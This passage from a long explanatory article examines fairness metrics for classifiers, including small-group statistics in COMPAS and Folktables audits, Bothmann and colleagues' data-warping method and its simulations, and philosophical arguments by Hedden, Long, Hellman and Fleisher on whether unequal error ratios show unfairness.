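| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Folktables, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

The intervention seems to widen the gap for four of the six models when all groups are included, but it narrows the gap for all six when the smallest groups are excluded. Excluding those groups also lowers the baseline equalized odds gap for gradient boosting on COMPAS from 1.000, the largest possible value, to 0.296.

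Some of the COMPAS figures are based on very few people. The values 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857 are four, five and six sevenths, the gaps that would result from comparing seven Asian defendants with one Native American defendant. The apparent improvement for gradient boosting, from six sevenths to four sevenths, could come from changed predictions for two people.

A minimum of 30 removes the worst cases but does not make the remaining figures precise. Narla also compares each group's selection rate with that of white respondents in Folktables, after using the method to equalise error rates. For the 33 Pacific Islanders, the ratio under gradient boosting rose from 0.72 to 1.03. If the model predicted a high income for 40% of them after the intervention, the 95% interval around 1.03 would be about 0.68 to 1.56, even if the rate for white respondents were known exactly.

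Leaving out small groups means nobody learns how the model treats them. Němeček and colleagues accept that this is a serious weakness of statistical methods for finding bias, but see value in checking every group that is large enough. Collecting more records for a small group, or combining several years of data, could make its figures usable.

### Absence of a gap or absence of data?

When a test finds no significant gap, the groups may be alike, or there may be too few people to detect a difference. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an auditing procedure to distinguish these two explanations. They tested it on artificial patient records for 16 medical conditions, with patients grouped in 15 ways, such as by sex, income or type of insurance. Because the records are artificial, the results can be used to judge the procedure but not to measure disparities among real patients.

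The procedure flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. For the other groups, it measures the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. The test shuffles the group labels among patients with the same outcome, leaving each patient's outcome and prediction unchanged, then recalculates the largest gap. It repeats this 5,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Small groups tend to produce extreme results, but the test accounts for this because every shuffle keeps the group sizes the same and also picks the largest gap.

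The audit involved 240 such tests, one for each combination of condition and grouping. At the usual 5% level, about 12 would be significant by chance even if there were no disparities. Roy and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

They also calculated a minimum detectable effect for each grouping, which is the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of finding. They assumed a rate of 0.30 and used the number of positive cases in the smallest group, n:

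minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / n)

With 30 positive cases, the result is 0.33. The table gives averages across the 16 conditions.

| Grouping | Largest gap | Positive cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Conditions with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 0.542 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 |
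| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gap between racial groups was larger than the gap by food security, but it was significant for fewer conditions because one racial group was very small. The gap of 0.113 between age groups was never significant, but the test could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 0.33, so this result does not show that the model treated age groups equally. In 12 of the 15 groupings, the observed gap was smaller than the test could reliably detect.

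That figure is only a rough guide. The gap by area deprivation was below its minimum but still significant for all 16 conditions. This is probably in part because the formula uses the smallest group, while the gap may also be large between bigger groups. For combinations of income and race, the smallest group had on average less than one positive case, and the formula gave a minimum of 2.98, although no gap can exceed 1. Roy and colleagues reported the gaps for these combinations but did not test them.

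### Repeating the experiment

Results can also vary when the test data stay the same. Narla fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, for all the classifiers, but apparently identical runs still gave different results. The cause was ThresholdOptimizer, which has its own seed and sometimes chooses at random between two thresholds for a person. Setting that seed made the results repeatable but did not show how much they would have varied with other seeds.

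Ordinary decisions about data handling also affect the results. In Narla's two runs on the law school data, gradient boosting ended with a selection rate gap of 0.030 when race was an input and 0.014 when it was not. As in the data on school pupils, the choice of records for setting a random forest's thresholds mattered much more. For a model of patients' use of health care, the gap grew from 0.089 to 0.253 when the thresholds were set on the training records, but shrank from 0.086 to 0.037 when they were set on records held back from training.

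Roy and colleagues measured variation more directly by testing two interventions in 48 runs, using three randomly generated sets of patients for each condition. Setting separate thresholds for each insurance group reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.509 to 0.224. The other intervention, Platt scaling, adjusts each group's scores to better match observed outcomes. It reduced the gap in 19 runs, increased it in 28 and left it unchanged in one. The average change was an increase of 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.024. A single run of Platt scaling could therefore have shown a small decrease or increase in the gap, depending on the random seed.

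## What happened to the ratios when the data were changed to model a fairer world?

The tests described so far changed only the predictions. The pre-processing method that Bothmann and colleagues proposed in 2023 also changes people's recorded outcomes. It estimates what each woman's savings, loan and credit risk would have been if gender had no effect on them, then trains and evaluates a model on those estimates. In the main simulation, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose from 0.872 to 1.000. In two variants, men and women also had equal selection rates afterwards, but the false positive rate ratio moved much further from 1.

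### A world without gender effects

The method tries to approximate the FiND ("fictitious, normatively desired") world, an idea from *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022). In this world, a protected attribute such as gender has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other characteristics.

The argument for it starts from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are equal in every respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter for a given task. Many laws require that gender not matter. But gender may affect people's real chances of repaying a loan, for example by leaving women with smaller savings. A lender that predicts those chances accurately will then treat men and women differently because of their gender. *What Is Fairness?* proposes using the chances people would have in the FiND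 world instead.

The credit example in Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker uses a causal graph with five variables: age, gender, loan size, whether the applicant has small savings, and credit risk (good or bad). Gender affects the loan size, the savings and the risk. The FiND world removes these three effects but keeps the effects of age, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may still have different chances. The label is 1 for a good risk, so a positive prediction benefits the applicant.

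In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) explain that if gender affects neither the applicants' characteristics nor their outcomes, men and women have the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions to the impossibility results. A model trained on data from such a world also has the same error rates for both groups, so all five ratios equal 1 apart from chance. Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of the protected attribute as unjust, but they note that another version of the FiND world keeps the effects that people consider acceptable.

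### How the method changes the data

Nobody can observe the FiND world, so the method approximates it by transforming real data into "warped" data. The main idea is to preserve ranks. In an example from Bothmann and colleagues' conference slides, a woman whose income is at the 5th percentile among women gets the income at the 5th percentile among men.

Age complicates this, because a 25-year-old's rank should take account of what people of that age usually earn or borrow. The method therefore ranks people by how far they are from the value a model predicts for them. For loan size it works as follows, with invented figures:

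1. The analyst trains one model on women and another on men to predict loan size from age. For 30-year-olds, the predictions are €2,500 for women and €3,000 for men.
2. The analyst subtracts the prediction from each person's real loan. A 30-year-old woman who wants €2,100 is €400 below the women's prediction.
3. The analyst ranks her difference among those of all women. Suppose it is at the 25% point.
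4. Among men, the difference at the 25% point is −€500.
5. The analyst adds this to the men's prediction for her age, which gives her a warped loan of €2,500.

The published formulas define the difference the other way round, as prediction minus real value, but still add it in the last step. Taken literally, the formulas would reverse the ranks, so this is probably a notation error.

The same steps apply to savings, except that the models predict a probability. A woman with small savings has a real value of 1, so if the women's model gives her a probability of 0.6, her difference is 0.4. Her warped value can be any number from −1 to 2, and a threshold turns it back into a yes or no when necessary.

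The analyst warps the outcome last. The two models for credit risk use loan size, savings and age. To get a woman's warped outcome, the analyst puts her warped loan size and savings into the men's model, along with her real age, and adds the difference at her rank among men. A threshold then classifies the outcome as a good or bad risk. The analyst doesn't change the men's data or anyone's age.

The analyst then trains an ordinary prediction model on the warped data without using gender. When a new woman applies, the method warps her loan size and savings before the model scores her, but it cannot warp her outcome because nobody knows it yet.

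Bothmann and colleagues compare warping with fairadapt, an earlier method from Plečko and Meinshausen's *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019). Both methods preserve ranks, but fairadapt estimates the whole distribution of each variable with a type of random forest, while warping uses differences from a prediction. Fairadapt also sets everyone's protected attribute to the same value, but warping changes only the variables that the attribute affects.

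### The simulation

Real data cannot show whether the method recovers the FiND world, so Bothmann and colleagues simulated both worlds. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated 10,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases, with 31% women, as in the German Credit data. The simulated real world included all the effects of gender. For the FiND world, they generated every woman's loan, savings and outcome as if she were a man, but kept her age. They trained a separate logistic regression on each version of the data and scored it against that version's labels. They added fairadapt in the paper's 2024 revision.

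The table gives the average ratios for the main setting, in which the method used the correct causal graph and warped women's data to men's level. The paper does not report the base rate ratio, so it is calculated here as precision ratio × selection rate ratio / true positive rate ratio. This formula is exact for each run and approximate for averages.

| Ratio, women to men | Real data | Warped data | Fairadapt | FiND world |
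|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.939 | 1.004 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Precision | 0.934 | 1.002 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| True positive rate | 0.956 | 1.003 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| False positive rate | 1.041 | 0.976 | 1.089 | 1.002 |
| Selection rate | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Base rate (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Checks passed, out of 5 | 1.44 | 4.70 | 4.27 | 4.60 |

With the real data, the model selected women less often and was less accurate for them. Warping the data brought all five ratios within 0.03 of 1, and the average number of checks passed rose from 1.44 to 4.70.

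The second-to-last row explains much of this. In the simulated real world, the share of women who were good risks was 0.85 times the share of men. In the warped data, the shares were equal. The model therefore achieved parity on outcomes that the method had changed, not on the original outcomes, where equal selection rates would have made the precision ratio 0.85 times the true positive rate ratio. The tables do not include the warped model's ratios against the original outcomes, so they do not show how many of the additional women it selected were good risks in the simulated real world.

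Other results from the simulation compare the warped data with the FiND world directly. Statistical tests at the 5% level found no difference between the two for loan size or credit risk in any run, and found one for savings in 0.4% of runs. The average gap between men's and women's predicted chances of being a good risk fell from 0.112 to −0.002, which put women very slightly ahead. The method also did well at identifying the women who were most disadvantaged in the real world. These results are stronger evidence than the ratios that the method worked in this simulation, because they measure how close it came to its target.

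### Why a fair world failed some checks

The FiND world was fair by construction but passed only 4.60 checks on average. Its average ratios were almost exactly 1, so the failures came from random variation, which often moves a false positive rate ratio outside a band as narrow as 0.95 to 1.05.

Judging by the average of 4.60, Bothmann and colleagues probably calculated the ratios on the training cases, or on a set of similar size. Even if the other four ratios passed in every run, the false positive rate ratio must have passed in at least 60% of runs to produce that average. The published ratios and the gap in average predictions imply that about 75% of men were good risks and that the model's false positive rate for them was about 0.26. At those rates, a set of 1,000 test cases would contain only about 80 women with negative labels, and the false positive rate ratio would pass less than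 20% of the time. With 10,000 cases, it would pass about half the time.

The warped data passed slightly more checks than the FiND world, 4.70 compared with 4.60, but this cannot mean that the warped data were fairer. The higher figure may arise because warping matches women's outcomes to those of the men in the same sample, while the FiND simulation draws each woman's outcome separately. Matching would remove some of the chance differences that caused the FiND world to fail checks.

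### Equal selection rates, unequal false positive rates

Bothmann and colleagues also tested what happens when the causal graph is wrong. In this variant, men and women had different age distributions, but the researchers warped the data as if gender had no effect on age.

| Ratio, women to men | Real data | Warped data | Fairadapt | FiND world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.910 | 1.035 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
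| Precision | 0.902 | 1.021 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| True positive rate | 0.940 | 1.021 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| False positive rate | 1.075 | 0.710 | 1.089 | 1.000 |
| Selection rate | 0.818 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Base rate (calculated) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Checks passed, out of 5 | 0.41 | 4.00 | 3.59 | 4.52 |

Four of the warped ratios are close to 1, but the false positive rate ratio fell from 1.075 to 0.710. The wrong graph also caused errors that the selection rate ratio does not show. Men's predicted chances were still 0.036 higher than women's on average, compared with 0.172 higher in the real data. The distribution of loan sizes differed detectably from the FiND world in 17% of runs.

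In the other variant, the graph was correct but the method warped men's data to women's level. The real data were the same as in the main setting.

| Ratio, women to men | Real data | Warped data | Fairadapt | FiND world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.939 | 0.939 | 1.017 | 1.000 |
| Precision | 0.934 | 0.954 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| True positive rate | 0.956 | 0.956 | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| False positive rate | 1.041 | 1.436 | 0.926 | 0.999 |
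| Selection rate | 0.872 | 1.001 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Base rate (calculated) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checks passed, out of 5 | 1.44 | 2.53 | 4.28 | 4.64 |

This time the false positive rate ratio rose to 1.436. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that the direction of warping makes no relevant difference, noting that the gap in average predictions shrank to 0.007 and that individuals' ranks barely depended on the direction. The direction did affect the general level of the predictions, which fell when men's data were changed. The selection rate ratio is about 1 in either direction, as it was for the bank's two routes to equal selection rates.

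The explanation left for the unusual false positive rates is that the model predicted one group better than the other. Unequal base rates cannot explain them, because the identity gives a base rate ratio of 1.00 in both variants. A lower threshold for one group cannot explain them either, because it would have made the selection rates unequal.

When the graph is wrong and the method warps women's data, women have a higher true positive rate, higher precision and a lower false positive rate than men, so the model separates their good and bad risks better. When the method warps men's data instead, the pattern reverses and the model predicts men better.

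The size of the effect is easier to judge from the share of selected people in each group who are bad risks. When the two groups have equal base rates and equal selection rates, the ratio of these shares equals the false positive rate ratio. This ratio and the precision ratio are enough to estimate both groups' shares.

| Variant | Selected women who are bad risks | Selected men who are bad risks |
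|---|---|---|
| Wrong graph, women warped | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Correct graph, men warped | 13.6% | 9.5% |

A false positive rate ratio of 0.71 therefore reflects a difference in precision of about 2 percentage points (95% versus 93%). The second difference is about 4 points.

Equal base rates alone do not guarantee parity. In the FiND world, women's loans, savings and outcomes are also related in the same way as men's, so a model can predict both groups equally well. Warping can equalize the base rates without reproducing that relationship.

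### A possible explanation

The paper does not explain why warping would make a group easier to predict. The threshold that turns warped outcomes into labels may be responsible, but this is a conjecture.

Real outcomes are partly random. Among applicants with a 65% chance of being a good risk, 35% turn out to be bad risks, and no model can predict which ones. Suppose a woman was a bad risk in the real data, the men's model gives her a probability of 0.65 after warping, and the difference at her rank among men is −0.10. Her warped outcome is 0.55, so with a threshold of 0.5 she becomes a good risk. A prediction model would probably classify someone with her characteristics the same way. People with high predicted chances are the most likely to cross the threshold like this, so the new labels may agree with the predictions more often than real outcomes would.

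Fairadapt's results give some support to the idea that the cause is the warping method rather than the simulated data. Both in the main setting and with the direction reversed, its base rate ratios were close to 1, but the group whose data it changed was slightly harder to predict, not easier. For example, when it adapted women's data in the main setting, their false positive rate was 1.089 times men's and their accuracy was 0.982 times men's.

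The conjecture fits the main setting less well. The method changed women's outcomes there too, but the false positive rate ratio was 0.976, and the model was only 0.4% more accurate for women than for men. Thresholding alone does not explain why the effect was so small there and so large in the other two settings. To test the conjecture, one could draw each warped outcome at random from the men's model instead of using a threshold, and see whether the false positive rate ratio returned to 1.

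### The German Credit data

Bothmann and colleagues also applied warping to the German Credit data. They used the same causal graph, which they chose for illustration and not because evidence supported it. They trained the models on 800 records and tested them on the other 200.

| Data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 71% | 71% | 1.00 |
| Warped | 70% | 75% | 1.07 |
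| Fairadapt | 72% | 69% | 0.96 |

Bothmann and colleagues describe the rise from 71% to 75% as better performance for the group that faced discrimination. They also warn that accuracy in the two worlds does not show which model is better, because the models predict different things. That warning deserves more weight, because the 75% measures agreement with women's warped outcomes. If warping makes outcomes easier to predict, accuracy could rise even if the model contains no more information about women.

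Chance could also explain the change. If 31% of the test records belonged to women, there were about 62 of them, and a change of 4 percentage points would be two or three people. The 95% interval around 75% would run from about 64% to 86%.

The method's effect is clearer in the predictions than in the ratios. Every woman's predicted chance of being a good risk rose, while the average for men did not change significantly. The largest increases went to young women with small savings. For one 22-year-old, the predicted chance rose from 0.58 to 0.79 after the method changed her savings from small to not small and her loan from 1,567 to 2,095. Across the data, savings changed far more than loan size, which suggests that much of the estimated gender effect passed through savings. Some men's predictions also changed, although their own data had not, because the model had learned from the changed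 data about women. The predicted chance fell by 0.04 for each of two older men, for example.

*Privilege Scores* (2025) develops this kind of comparison between the predictions for a person in the real world and in a fair one. The comparison works with different definitions of the fair world, but it requires a way to make predictions in both worlds.

The paper also gives the number of checks passed for German Credit, which at first sight is the study's most impressive result.

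| Model | Gender used as an input | Checks passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, all inputs | Yes | 1 |
| Real data, without gender | No | 3 |
| Fairadapt | No | 4 |
| Warped data | No | 5 |

The increase from 1 to 5 checks reflects both warping the data and leaving out gender, which the first model uses. Leaving out gender alone raises the count from 1 to 3, so the increase from 3 to 5 is a fairer measure of the effect of warping.

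These counts are also difficult to compare with those from the simulation, because the paper states a tolerance of 0.95 for the simulation but none for the German Credit figure. Wiśniewski and Biecek's software, which drew the figure, uses 0.8 by default. The reported accuracies don't show which tolerance the figure used. For the warped data, 75% divided by 70% is 1.07, which passes at 0.8 but fails at 0.95. The figure shows a pass, which would suggest a tolerance of 0.8. But for the real data, 71% divided by 71% is 1.00, which passes at any tolerance, and the figure shows a fail. The first model passes only the true positive rate check.

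The figure and the accuracies must therefore come from different models or different records. Until someone resolves this by rerunning the published code, the counts are weak evidence about how much warping changed the ratios in these data.

### A later test on mortgages

Leininger and colleagues tested warping and fairadapt again, first on 25 simulated datasets with groups of equal size and then on 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022. Of the mortgage applicants, 5.2% were black and the rest were white. Lenders approved 48.6% of the black applicants and 67.9% of the white ones. A positive prediction means approval in the mortgage data but a risk of not repaying in the simulation.

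They report gaps between groups instead of ratios. The table converts their figures to percentage points.

| Measure | Simulation, real | Simulation, warped | Simulation, FiND | Mortgages, real | Mortgages, warped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 19.1 | 0.6 |
| True positive rate | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 1.0 |
| False positive rate | 21.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
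| Precision | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 10.9 | 2.5 |

Warping greatly reduced all four gaps in the mortgage data. Fairadapt did about as well, leaving no gap above 1.1 points. In the simulation, the precision gap rose from 1.4 to 2.9 points after warping, and the false positive rate gap remained the largest of the four. This fits the earlier finding that warping equalises selection rates more completely than error rates. But the figures do not show whether the model predicted better for the warped group.

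Leininger and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of new predictions from that of new labels. They trained a series of models on the real data, each with a stronger penalty than the last for a gap between the groups' average predictions. They scored these models by AUC on several versions of the test data. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. As the gap closed, the AUC fell on the real test data but rose on the warped, fairadapt and FiND versions.

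They conclude that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappears in a fair world. This follows largely from how the test works, because a model that predicts equal outcomes will match the labels better once they have been made equal. But the result does show that the choice of labels can decide whether an intervention seems to help or harm performance.

The warped labels also represent different things in the two credit examples. In the mortgage data, the original label is a lender's decision, which may have been discriminatory, and the warped label estimates what the lender would have decided if race had no effect. In the German Credit example, the label describes the borrower's credit risk, and changing it from bad to good does not make the borrower more likely to repay a real loan.

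## Do unequal ratios show that a model is unfair?

Unequal ratios can be evidence that a model is unfair, but they do not prove it, because a model can treat equally risky people alike and still produce them. The strength of that evidence depends on what else an analyst knows about the groups. Much of the argument about this goes back to COMPAS.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending for 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants. The published error rates imply that these are precision figures. ProPublica objected to the false positive rates, and *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the counts behind them. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly predicted reoffending for 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants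 (23.5%).

Northpointe rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on precision and calibration. ProPublica answered that these measures suit the judges who use the scores, but that defendants whom COMPAS wrongly classifies as future criminals see the matter differently.

According to *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024), Northpointe accepted that a score is less accurate for a group whose true positive rate ratio is below 1 and whose false positive rate ratio is above 1. If only one of these conditions holds, Northpointe considered the result inconclusive. Both ratios are above 1 for black defendants, so the COMPAS result is inconclusive under the company's own rule.

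*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too large a share of people who reoffended. Correcting this lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers precision but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. If the correction reduces the odds of reoffending by the same factor in both groups, precision falls to about 54% for black defendants and 50% for white ones, and the precision ratio moves only from 1.07 to 1.08. Correcting the data therefore does not settle the dispute for either side.

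Calibration by group means that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label, whichever group they belong to. For every score s:

P(positive label | score s, group A) = P(positive label | score s, group B)

The stricter version in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also requires this chance to equal s. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so only the weaker version applies to them directly. Fleisher notes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that models trained only for accuracy are often calibrated anyway, which makes some researchers doubt that calibration is very useful for detecting bias.

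### Exact scores, unequal ratios

Suppose the invented bank's scores are exactly right, so that in both groups 80% of applicants who score 0.8 repay, 60% of those who score 0.6 repay, and so on. The bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5. In group A, half of the 1,000 applicants score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In group B, half score 0.6 and half score 0.1.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio B/A |
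|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.54 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The bank approves 500 people in each group. Group A has 500 defaulters, and the bank approves 100 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. Group B has 650 defaulters, and the bank approves 200 of them, a rate of about 31%. Group B's rate is higher because its approved applicants are closer to the threshold, even though the bank applies the same rule to everyone.

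To bring the false positive rate ratio to 1, the bank could turn down a random 175 of group B's approved applicants, 105 of whom would have repaid. It could instead lend to about 67 more people in group A who score 0.2, about 54 of whom would default. Either way, applicants with the same chance of repaying would get different decisions.

The example shows that ratios can be unequal even when the scores are accurate and there is a single threshold, but it does not show that these two conditions are enough for fairness. Fleisher describes a case from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores applicants only by postcode. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated. But the bank chose to use postcodes in order to turn down black applicants, most of whom live in poorer areas.

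### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and argues that almost none of the proposed criteria is necessary for fairness. In his thought experiment, people receive coins at random and go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

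Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads. The base rates are therefore equal, but all five ratios differ from 1.

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
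| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Hedden considers eleven criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration. Yet the algorithm ignores which room people are in, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Errors are more common in room B because its coins' chances of heads are closer to 0.5, which makes the flips harder to predict. Hedden concludes that violating the other ten criteria does not make an algorithm unfair, although it may still be some evidence of unfairness.

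One objection is that these predictions have no consequences for anyone, so the question of fairness does not arise. Hedden answers that the example could include payoffs for each prediction and outcome, and that the algorithm would still not treat anyone differently because of their room.

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi raise another objection. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) explains that the label on a coin describes that coin alone, and someone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Machine learning instead predicts what one person will do from data about other people. Viganò et al. accept that Hedden's argument is correct for coins but say it leaves open whether the criteria are necessary for this other kind of prediction.

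Fleisher replies that a small change to the example meets the objection. Suppose the coins come from factory runs, all the coins in a run have the same bias, and the labels are based on how earlier coins from the run landed. The algorithm now predicts from data about other coins, and it still seems fair. Hedden's paper includes a similar variation in which a calibrated algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as loan defaults, and the people are then assigned to rooms at random.

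These replies refute the claim that the criteria are strictly necessary, since one counterexample is enough. But the coin example is little evidence of how often a fair process produces such gaps. If someone divided these 40 coins at random between two rooms of 20, this exact split would come up about once in 138 billion tries. With thousands of people in each room, random assignment would make all five ratios very close to 1. An auditor who found large gaps would therefore have good reason to think something other than chance had sorted people into the rooms. Hedden also acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect people's characteristics and behaviour and have been grounds for oppression.

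### What does a false positive rate measure?

Long argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all. In his view, any decision based on a prediction exposes people to a risk of error, and a fair procedure gives proper weight to their interests when it does so. The threshold expresses that weight. In the simplest version of his argument, someone should act when the chance of a positive label exceeds

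cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If jailing someone unnecessarily is three times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If unnecessary detention does more harm to members of one group, that group should have a higher threshold, whatever its base rate.

Calibration matters on this account because miscalibrated scores change the risk threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, and a judge detains everyone who scores 8. Detention would then be unnecessary for 40% of the black defendants with that score, compared with 20% of the white defendants.

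To show that false positive rates can differ between groups, Long imagines a teacher grading two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2. In both sections, 80% of those Bs are correct, so 2 are mistakes in section 1 and 4 in section 2. If a B is the positive prediction, the false positive rate is the share of A papers that get a B, which is 2 / 20 = 10% in section 1 and 4 / 10 = 40% in section 2.

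A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long thinks the student is mistaken, because a B had a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. The student has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, and so no grounds to complain that the teacher was unfair to section 2.

The example checks calibration only for the Bs. An A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 but only 6 of 10 in section 2, so the grades as a whole are not calibrated. The false positive rates also do not show why the results differed between sections. The good papers in section 2 may have been harder to recognise, in which case moving the student's paper to section 1 would not have changed his grade, and Long is right. But the teacher may instead have graded identical papers differently in the two sections, which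 would give the student a good reason to prefer section 1.

Long's other main argument is independent of this example. Suppose a court uses COMPAS to choose who gets a cash payment meant to help people at high risk of a new arrest. Black defendants would again have a higher false positive rate, and equalising the rates would require a higher threshold for them. Some black defendants would then lose the payment while white defendants at the same risk received it. If unequal false positive rates were always unfair, there would be some reason to raise the threshold here, and Long thinks there is none.

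With calibrated scores and a single threshold, the group with the lower base rate can have the higher false positive rate. This happens with the bank's exact scores, where group B has the lower base rate (35% against 50%) but the higher false positive rate. Long's claim that the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate is therefore not true in general, though it holds under the conditions of Camp's theorem. The argument's ethical point still holds, because equalising the rates would still require treating people with equal chances differently.

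### Two defences of error rates

Hellman (2020) disagrees about which measures matter. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, she argues that precision and calibration are poorly suited to assessing fairness because they concern what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how people are treated. She prefers to compare each group's false positive rate with its false negative rate, which shows the kind of error a tool leans towards.

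| Example | Group | False positive rate / false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black defendants | 1.60 |
| COMPAS | White defendants | 0.49 |
| Bank with exact scores | Group A | 1.00 |
| Bank with exact scores | Group B | 2.15 |

Hellman treats a difference between groups on this measure as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. This caution is needed because the bank would also arouse suspicion, even though its scores are exact.

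Her distinction between belief and action is hard to maintain, because judges act on what they believe. In Long's example of miscalibrated scores, a false belief about what a score of 8 means leads judges directly to treat black defendants more harshly.

Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the model more accurate, which may require using race. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people, and a model that includes race could weigh it differently for each group. She argues that American constitutional law allows this use of race more often than developers assume.

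Souverain and Égré defend equal error rates by asking what would happen to the same person in a different group. They studied a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, and imagined a lender using it. A young high earner could ask whether an older person with the same income would be more likely to get a loan. Their software, FairDream, gives errors about disadvantaged groups more weight in training. After this intervention, the model recognised 89% of high earners in the youngest age group and 88% in the next. It wrongly predicted a high income for 3% of lower earners in the youngest group and 4% in the next. The model still predicted a high income for a much smaller share of the youngest group, but a young person's chances now barely differed from those of an older person with the same income.

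They limit this defence to labels that people can trust. Whether someone earns more than $50,000 is a fact, but the "good risk" label in the German Credit data may reflect a biased judgement, and a model with equal error rates would then reproduce the bias.

It also matters whether the outcome is already settled when the model predicts it. A person's income is, so it makes sense to ask how the model treats two people with the same income. But nobody yet knows who will repay a loan or commit another crime. Two defendants who will not reoffend may have had very different chances of doing so, and a court can respond only to those chances. Long similarly distinguishes decisions under risk from lotteries among people whose outcomes are already known.

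### Ratios as evidence

The philosophers disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hedden accepts that unequal ratios may be some evidence of unfairness, and Long accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of miscalibration or underlying inequality. Fleisher builds his account on this idea, arguing that no statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but that satisfying or violating one can be evidence for or against it. Further information can weaken or outweigh that evidence.

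His counterexamples include one to calibration, the one criterion that Hedden's coin example does not rule out. In it, a city wants to remove lead paint from houses. Missing a house could poison a child, while treating a safe one costs little, so the city's system gives every house the top score. Lead paint is more common in black homeowners' houses, so a top score is more often correct for them. The scores are therefore not calibrated by group, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

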